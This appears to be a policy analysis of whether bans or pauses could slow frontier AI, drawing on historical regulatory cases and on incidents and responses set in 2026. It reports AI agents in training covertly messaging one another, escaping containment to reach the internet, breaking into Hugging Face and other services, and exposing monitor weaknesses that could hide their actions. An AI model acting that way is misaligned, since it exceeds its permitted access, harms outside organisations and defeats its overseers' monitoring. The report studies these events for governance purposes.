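The clearest difference is that the lasting bans came before many people depended on the activity. No airline had a supersonic service in 1973, and few European farmers had switched to modified seed. The drilling ban, by contrast, put existing jobs at risk. It also had an expiry date, whereas the supersonic rule would stay in force until someone repealed it. Four cases, chosen partly because of how they ended, cannot prove these conditions are necessary, but they suggest what to look for.

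### Would a ban on frontier AI last?

Low demand would be the hardest condition for a ban on frontier AI (the most capable existing models) to meet. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and businesses and armies want better systems. But a ban on training more capable models could let people keep the ones they already have, and they might not campaign hard for improvements they had never seen.

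Existing models are the obvious substitute for more capable ones. A lawyer who uses one to summarise documents may not need anything better, and a specialised program might give a hospital most of what it wants. But an older model would do little to satisfy a government that thinks its rival is building a better one, or patients who hope that more capable AI will find a cure that ordinary research has missed.

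Only a few companies train frontier models, so a ban would directly stop the work of relatively few people. Some developers might welcome a ban that also stopped their competitors. But the companies are rich, and chip makers, builders and investors would lose money too. They would have much more to lose than the service companies that won an injunction against the drilling ban in about two weeks.

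Large training runs are easier to detect than searches for better algorithms, because they need a data centre full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A search for better algorithms could run on computers that a company openly uses for something else, so inspectors would need to know what the computers were doing.

A ban would resemble the drilling moratorium in its timing, because AI is already a large industry and companies have paid for data centres in the expectation of training better models. Supporters of a ban could reply that nobody depends on the next generation of models yet, so the best time to forbid it is before customers build businesses on it, though that argument gets weaker with every release.

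Legislators could at least leave out an expiry date, so that opponents would have to win a vote to end the ban. The supersonic rule shows how long a ban on an unpopular activity can last before someone campaigns to lift it. But AI already has powerful advocates, and a president who imposed the ban by executive order could lift it just as easily.

European governments did not fear for their security when American farmers planted genetically modified crops. Few governments would be as relaxed about a foreign lead in military AI. An agreement among the leading countries might ease this fear, but each would have to be confident it could detect cheating by the others.

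A ban by one country would probably be short-lived, like the drilling moratorium, rather than lasting as long as the supersonic rule. It could last longer if the disaster made people afraid to use AI themselves, because demand would then fall along with support for the industry.

### How much can a procedural regime slow a technology?

Procedural regimes let an industry carry on, but they may still slow it. The drug law of 1962 may have greatly reduced the number of new medicines. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula that no company has sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

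To estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to the size of the market, measured mainly by prescriptions. His model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, roughly 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the entire shortfall to the law.

The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. Peltzman's model already accounted for the earlier decline, and he answered that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a significant fall in important drugs. A better objection is that Peltzman's method can't separate the law's effects from those of other changes around 1962. Researchers may have used up the easiest discoveries, and thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley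 Lebergott argued that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If everything except the American law affected both countries equally, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. In their more detailed estimates, the law multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total increase.

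This estimate is more convincing than Peltzman's, though the British data include only two years before 1962. It could also be too low, because British companies developed drugs for the American market, so the American law probably raised their costs too.

Paperwork was part of the burden on drug companies. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968. The FDA's average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

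Officials also had reason to be cautious long after the public had forgotten thalidomide. Congress often held hearings about drugs that the FDA should not have approved, but the agency's commissioner said he could not find any hearing about its failure to approve one. Patients injured by a drug can testify, but those whom an unapproved drug might have helped may never know it. Seidman describes an FDA official so suspicious of drug companies that the agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. During those years, the approval process for them worked much like a ban. The FDA later removed some of the bottlenecks, so an approval process can also speed up without a new law.

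A similar regime for AI might slow development less than these figures suggest if it only raised costs. Suppose a company's research budget doubles every year. A rule that doubled the cost of each new model would put the company one year behind schedule, but the delay would not grow.

Compulsory waiting would be a greater obstacle to an intelligence explosion. In Ord's model, explosive growth requires the time between generations of AI to shrink towards zero. If each generation had to pass a seven-month review before a company could use it to build the next, that time could never fall below seven months. Progress could still be fast if each generation were a large improvement, but it could not keep accelerating as it does in Ord's model. The review would also have to cover unreleased AI models, or it would leave the same gap as American drug law before 1962, which hardly regulated experiments.

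## How long did AI companies stop after the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers during security tests. The break-ins caused no known injuries. Without waiting for a new law, both companies paused some of their training and testing, mostly for a few weeks, but they kept selling their products. Both released new models that September.

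### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July breach back to May, when the company was training research models it did not intend to release. It ran many copies of each model as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and it intended most of them to work separately. Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another in software they shared, and then a way to reach the internet.

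An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a security alert on July 5 did not understand its significance. They repaired the software, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had set up a new message board. The FAA similarly let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash.

The agents were taking a hacking test in which they had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents looked for solutions elsewhere, and from July 11 they broke into the servers of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Many of them already had the answer they needed, so the attack did not improve their scores.

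METR (2026) investigated the attack independently with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and that 700 of them took part. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which the company did not name.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. OpenAI found this out on July 20 and announced it the next day. It now calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and that he was a little surprised more people did not feel the same (The Straits Times, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*).

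### Anthropic's disclosure and a second OpenAI incident

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models had reached outside organisations' systems during security tests. Reuters reports that the company blamed a mistake in the setup of an outside partner's test environment. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not shown that its models could misbehave so seriously.

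OpenAI's next incident did much less damage. On September 20 an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool found nothing useful, so it exploited a configuration error to question a public chatbot on the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes. The system then failed to stop the agent automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

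### What the companies paused

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that do well. Models can also learn to cheat at this stage if cheating earns a good score.

After the July breach, OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It resumed a restricted form of this work fairly quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

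OpenAI also stopped some work for a reason other than the breach. On August 7 it announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely damaging cyberattacks, and it stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security standards. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) notes that Astra had played no part in the breach.

The table lists the main pauses and delays of 2026 from July onwards.

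| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face breach and concern about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Most research, customer products | Two weeks | Resumed with tighter security and more monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest run | The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until August 28, from an undisclosed date | OpenAI restarted the run |
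| Anthropic, security tests | Its three incidents | Outside security tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | Most training, customer products | "Several weeks" | Resumed by August 31, according to Reuters |
| Anthropic, training | The same | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Other training, customer products | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Mostly resumed by August 31 |
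| OpenAI, September | Unauthorised internet access on September 20 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Less capable models, customer products | 11 days | Resumed on October 1 without live internet access |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests | Public release | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended | OpenAI was still holding it back on November 18 |
| Anthropic, next model | No incident, according to the company | The first stage of training | Sale and release of other models | At least six weeks | Training due to start in January at the earliest |

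OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days, according to its own statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It does not plan to resume training the model that got onto the internet.

The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its instructions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back for more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI treats use by its own employees as a separate stage before public release, so shelving a release doesn't necessarily prevent the company from using the model in research.

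### How much did the pauses stop?

The pauses were short compared with earlier halts in other industries. OpenAI's largest run was on hold for at most 39 days after the company traced the breach to its own models. The American moratorium on deepwater drilling lasted about four and a half months, the recombinant DNA moratorium seven months, and the grounding of the 737 MAX in the United States more than twenty months. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 of the 133 days between July 20 and November 30.

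The pauses were also narrow. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the August measures stopped a specific part of OpenAI's high-risk training and testing, while most research and deployment continued. Anthropic paused training only for certain kinds of task. It had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by August 31, though according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, some high-risk tasks still needed a manual review or better monitoring software.

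However, these pauses interrupted the work that matters most to an intelligence explosion. In September, OpenAI kept serving customers but stopped training its best models and using them internally, whereas Boeing had kept building the MAX while it was grounded. A halt like OpenAI's, if it lasted, would hinder AI self-improvement far more than withdrawing a chatbot from sale.

The companies could also act faster than a regulator. OpenAI's September pause began on the day of the incident, whereas the FAA grounded the MAX only after a second crash. A company doesn't need to hold hearings or establish legal authority before it stops its own work, but it can restart just as easily.

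OpenAI ended its September pause once it had repaired its containment. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has built what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages, so that agents can still learn to search and browse. This resembles the move to underground nuclear testing, though agents seem harder to contain. OpenAI asked teams of its agents to look for ways out, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. The company had to fix these flaws before it resumed training.

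The safeguards that remained after the pauses may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. If a company's computing power doubled every year and all of its work carried this overhead, it would be delayed by about three months. OpenAI's real delay is probably smaller, because only part of its work carries the overhead, but the overhead lasts as long as the monitoring does. OpenAI also now writes a safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe, before any training run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

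Both companies also moved staff. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but Gizmodo reports that this began in early April, so the July disclosures can't have prompted it.

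Five months of voluntary pauses at two companies are little to generalise from. The record contains no case in which an AI system killed people during training or a company had to stop for so long that its customers left, and it includes only pauses that the companies chose to disclose. A deadlier incident could lead to a much longer halt, or a company facing lawsuits and falling revenue might be more reluctant to admit that it needed one. According to UNIAN's report on the September pause, OpenAI has acknowledged that it may have to pause again if new problems appear.

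### What the companies released in the meantime

Altman has said that slowing down does not mean stopping. "Progress has been rapid and will continue to be," he wrote in September, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than a month after slowing work on the model, though the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11 demand was so high that the company had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. It did so because it was short of computing power, not because of a safety concern.

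Two of OpenAI's rivals announced new models during its September pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the pause began. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, the day before the pause ended, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, though at first only some customers could use it. These releases show that a rival can gain ground in less than two weeks by keeping to its schedule. They aren't evidence that either company sped up to exploit the pause, because both models must have been in preparation long before September 20.

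The companies were also competing over which was safer. In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused some of its training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities got ahead of the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

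Anthropic also had the longest release delay earlier in the year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, withholding even one model can set a company back substantially, and stopping training altogether would set it back further.

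### A delay that no incident caused

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei called the decision proactive and said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

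Taken at face value, this decision is evidence that companies sometimes stop without something going wrong first. But it came four months after Anthropic's own disclosures and two months after OpenAI's second pause, and those events may have made the company more cautious even if none of them was the immediate cause.

The delay is also meant to be limited. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down enough to proceed safely. Along with the delay, he announced an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve its successors.

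The software blog Tech Trenches was unimpressed, pointing out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it had "recently" decided to postpone pretraining of a new model "for more than a month", and listed this among the risks to investors. Its shares began trading on November 19, and the essay that presented the delay as a safety measure appeared eleven days later.

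Anthropic had meanwhile released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. Delaying pretraining has little immediate effect on sales, because customers would not have received the resulting model for some time anyway. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches concedes that some of the rise may have come from funds that had to buy the shares that day for another reason.

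### Can anyone outside check?

The blog Tech Trenches mainly objects that outsiders cannot confirm the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin, and the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Although the prospectus makes the delay less novel, the blog still accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences.

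It was also hard to tell when OpenAI's pauses began and ended. The Insider, citing The Guardian, reported that the company would not say when its summer slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace. OpenAI restarted training on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23, so for three weeks people who relied on its public statements could easily have believed that the pause was still in force. Reports of the same announcement also conflicted on whether Anthropic's summer pause had ended. Reuters reported on August 31 that outside security testing had resumed, while Gizmodo wrote that the announcement gave no date for testing to resume.

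The companies' answer is to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with them. METR was there from August 12 to October 29. According to Tech Trenches' summary, its published findings concern the pace of progress. METR estimated that AI capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because Anthropic was using its own AI. METR left before the delayed training run had been due to start, so it could not have established whether Anthropic kept its word.

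METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, while the company was responding to the breach. The researchers examined the system that monitors OpenAI's agents and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. Their review covered the system as it stood on July 21 and did not examine the pause.

The evaluators' arrangement with OpenAI also limited what they could tell others. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but in October The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that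 METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. The evaluators described their access as deep and expected more openness in future reviews.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, praises both companies for letting evaluators in but argues that neither has fully provided the employee-like access it promised, partly because each is protecting trade secrets. Those secrets could make pauses especially hard to verify, since an evaluator would need to know what the company's computers were working on, which is also what a rival would most like to know.

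## What did the public and governments do after the incidents of 2026?

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, most Americans already thought AI was developing too fast, and polls show no clear rise in that opinion afterwards. Politicians introduced bills, demanded explanations and signed a voluntary agreement with the companies. By early December 2026, the incidents had led to no new federal law, and the only known pauses in training were ones the companies had chosen.

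### Did the incidents change public opinion?

Four polls in 2026 asked Americans whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Fox News polled voters in January (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*), and YouGov (2026) asked the question twice that spring. After the incidents, the AP-NORC research centre polled 2,140 adults (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

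| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 64% | About 25% | 8% |

The September figure is one point below the last one before the breach. The two YouGov results, less than three weeks apart, differ by six points, so the answer can vary by more than one point without any disaster.

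Democrats and Republicans may have grown further apart on AI. In the second YouGov poll, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In a different pollster's September survey, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. The two pollsters may classify party supporters differently, but Republicans had also heard President Trump dismiss warnings about AI as a hoax.

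The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 per cent of 1,277 adults polled by Reuters/Ipsos in September thought AI was having a negative effect on society. That was up from 36 per cent in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. But if the August sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The August poll also came after OpenAI's disclosure in July, so the rise can't show how people first reacted to it.

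Public concern about AI had been growing for years. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in late June that 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021 and 50 per cent in 2025. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74 per cent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent a year earlier.

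In the autumn, people mostly wanted AI development to slow down, not stop. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent said slowing it would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 interviews the same week, reports that very few people wanted a complete stop and that most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The 2024 study of election campaigns had found more support for a ban, even among people who had not read about deceptive uses of AI. Some people who support a ban when it is the only option they are asked about may prefer a slowdown if they can choose one.

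Most voters already preferred caution before the incidents. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. When Reuters/Ipsos offered a similar choice in September 2026, 73 per cent of respondents put safe development ahead of staying in the lead.

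The concern, whatever its cause, lasted into October. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes a poll of 2,545 adults on October 9–13 in which 57 per cent called AI bad for society. Two-thirds said the federal government was doing too little to regulate it, a smaller share than in Quinnipiac's March poll, though the two polls worded the question differently.

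It is harder to say how many people cared enough about the issue to base their vote on it. Days before the November 3 elections, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) said that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. But *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor". Both can be true, because a voter can call several issues major and still rank AI well below the cost of living. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

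### Why data centres became the target

Many more people live near a proposed data centre than near an AI laboratory, and local governments can block new data centres. In the October poll, 66 per cent opposed new data centres in the United States and 72 per cent opposed one in their own community. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

The campaign against data centres began before the July breach. Around the start of June, YouGov found that 60 per cent of respondents opposed local construction. In June, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also introduced a bill for a national moratorium on new data centres until Congress passed protections against the dangers of AI. The bill had not become law when NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) described it after the elections.

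Much of the anger was about electricity. RealClearPolling describes a survey, apparently from early 2026, that asked people for their biggest concern. Higher electricity costs came first at 29 per cent, followed by blackouts at 24 per cent and job losses at 21 per cent. Only 12 per cent would support a data centre that added $50 a month to energy prices. HR NEWS also concluded that the backlash was more about electric bills than abstract fears.

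Fear for jobs was more widespread than fear of extinction. In Pew's June survey, 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years. London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reports that 53 per cent worried in June about a job in their own household. The October poll asked people to rate several dangers separately:

| Possible result of AI's growth | Share who saw a high risk |
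|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking came first, which fits what happened in July. But the question did not distinguish between criminals using AI to break into computers and AI agents breaking in against their developers' wishes. Someone worried only about criminals might want more AI for defence.

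Politicians can respond to complaints about electricity without restricting AI. In March, the White House asked Congress for laws to protect children and keep electricity costs from surging, among other aims. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change the federal permit process and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. If data centres paid for their own power, many of their neighbours would have less reason to object, much as mothers had less reason to object to nuclear tests once the tests moved underground.

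Restrictions on construction could still slow AI later. Praveen Agrawal, head of Indian operations at OakNorth, a company that relies heavily on AI, told NDTV that capacity already under construction should keep new models on schedule until 2028. He saw a bigger risk to projects planned for later years. This is one executive's forecast, but it fits what happened to American nuclear power after orders stopped.

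### Calls for a slowdown from inside the industry

On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, AI company employees published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Semafor reported that more than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive and senior figures at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories called for "technical and governance tools" that could provide more time to deal with emerging risks. Employees could sign without agreeing that their company should stop anything now.

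The heads of the companies went further. On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay. OpenAI had already begun asking members of Congress to pass a mandatory national safety law. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that OpenAI also wanted global standards, even if they slowed improvements in its models.

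The companies had commercial reasons to say this. A rule that slowed every company would keep each from losing customers to the others. The largest could pay for audits that a small rival might not be able to afford. A national law could also replace stricter state laws. The main bipartisan bill on frontier AI, as introduced, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas.

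Their political spending adds to the suspicion. Leading the Future, a campaign network set up in 2025 to support policies the industry favors, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, according to HR NEWS. The two largest industry-funded networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, then largely withdrew from the general election once they saw how the public felt.

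The warnings could be true even if they served the companies' interests. A company that was sincerely frightened but expected its rivals to continue would also ask for a rule that bound everyone. Better evidence of sincerity would be whether the companies supported a rule that burdened them more than it burdened their competitors, or accepted one they could not revise. The agreement they signed that September was voluntary, so it did not show whether they would.

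### What the US government did

The federal government had used binding powers against AI models before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the Commerce Department had used export-control law to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because they could hack so well. This did not require a new law or a disaster. But the restriction limited access to finished models, and by November Anthropic had released successors to both.

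On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow or shut down dangerous AI systems, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee four months later and that it would not count incidents during structured testing, even though the July breach began in a test.

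President Trump's statements about regulation changed several times. After the breach and the employees' petition, he suggested there could be further controls, Semafor reported. By mid-September he opposed regulation again, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On September 29 he signed the White House Accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* notes that the accord left room for later regulation but relied mainly on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump described it as self-policing. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll described in Sky TG24's *Trump non prende abbastanza sul serio i rischi legati all'AI?* (2026), 57 per cent of respondents said his administration had not taken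 the risks seriously enough or had not dealt with them at all.

The White House also had a voluntary security framework for reviewing frontier models before wide release. It gave a handful of companies an outline in August but had not published the details by mid-September, and a campaign group sued to obtain them.

An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. An inquiry can lead to binding orders, but it does not itself require a company to stop work.

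In late September, after a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to discuss AI incidents. The channel might help them avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it did not commit either country to slow AI development.

Several states were already passing AI laws when the incidents happened. Illinois enacted one on July 6, five days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. California's governor signed two more by early September. SB 813 provides for independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, before the incidents, though the incidents may have made them easier to pass. Neither law requires a shutdown switch, which the governor had rejected in an earlier bill.

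The table separates the main measures by legal force and by cause.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Binding? | Caused by the incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | By July | Yes | No, by the models' hacking abilities |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 23 | No, still a bill | Yes |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | By early September | Yes, but with later deadlines | No, already under consideration |
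| US-China incident channel | September | No | Possibly in part |
| White House Accord | September 29 | No | Probably in part |

### Congress before and after the elections

A researcher's resignation may have done more than the July breach to start negotiations in the Senate. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. LaCasse reports that his resignation was the main reason Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune began work on a bipartisan safety bill. Coxon's warning was about the future of AI, whereas the breach had harmed a single company, and people could understand the warning without having to interpret a technical failure.

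Congress had little time to act. The House was in recess until November, and on September 16 Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance of passing anything before the elections was essentially gone. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI sixteen questions about the breach, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed.

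On November 3 Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Two days after the election, shares in the chip makers Nvidia and AMD fell 9.3 per cent and 17.3 per cent. NDTV attributed the fall to fears that the new Congress would restrict AI, though Nvidia was also facing a scandal over its chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy.

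The new Democratic majorities will take office in January 2027 and are too small to override a presidential veto, which requires two-thirds of each house. If every member voted and every Democrat agreed, they would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans do support restrictions. Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

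In early December, Democrats still disagreed about whether to set up a special committee on AI, partly because the heads of existing committees wanted to keep their authority over the subject. They also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which had grown out of a June draft, to include disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. WPXI reported on December 4 that there was still no consensus on which ideas could become law.

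Some public pressure remained. That week a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development. It modelled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. In November more than two dozen House members had also formed a cross-party caucus that plans to investigate AI malfunctions and advise Congress quickly. These groups could help pass legislation after a later incident because they will already have contacts and proposals.

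The state laws mostly concerned assessments, audits and disclosure, and companies could keep training their models. The federal rule that came closest to restricting training applied to China. The Commerce Department issued it as an interim rule on November 16 to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. It could make it harder for them to train large models, but its purpose was to enforce existing limits on China's access to American chips.

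## What would a halt have to cover to stop AI from improving AI?

AI companies can stop work at several points, from the first small test of an idea to the sale of a finished model. To prevent an intelligence explosion, a halt would have to keep AI systems from doing the research that makes their successors more capable. People could still use existing products, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out.

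### Six places to stop

| What stops | Would this alone stop self-improvement? | Could outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | No | Yes, as soon as customers got the model |
| Use inside the company | Only if the ban covered every model, including older ones | Not without access to company records |
| Large training runs | No | Partly, because a data centre is visible but its work is not |
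| Use of AI for research | Yes, though human researchers could carry on | Not without access to company records |
| Small experiments | Probably not, though better methods would be harder to find | Hardly ever |
| Computing power | Only if companies lost much of what they already have | New data centres, yes; a new use for old ones, no |

A ban on releasing new models would be the easiest to police, but it would let the research continue. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that holding models back for longer safety tests doesn't slow the growth of their capabilities.

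A limit on large training runs would leave a similar gap. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on the computing power used in training would not pause progress, even if it were set below what companies commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Research would shift to work the cap still allowed, as nuclear testing moved underground.

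A ban on using AI for AI research would stop the right activity, but inspectors would have to recognise it. A model repairing a billing system and a model designing a new training method may both be writing code. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that auditors could learn to tell the difference if they could examine what the models were doing. Small experiments would be even harder to police, because they need few chips and look like ordinary work.

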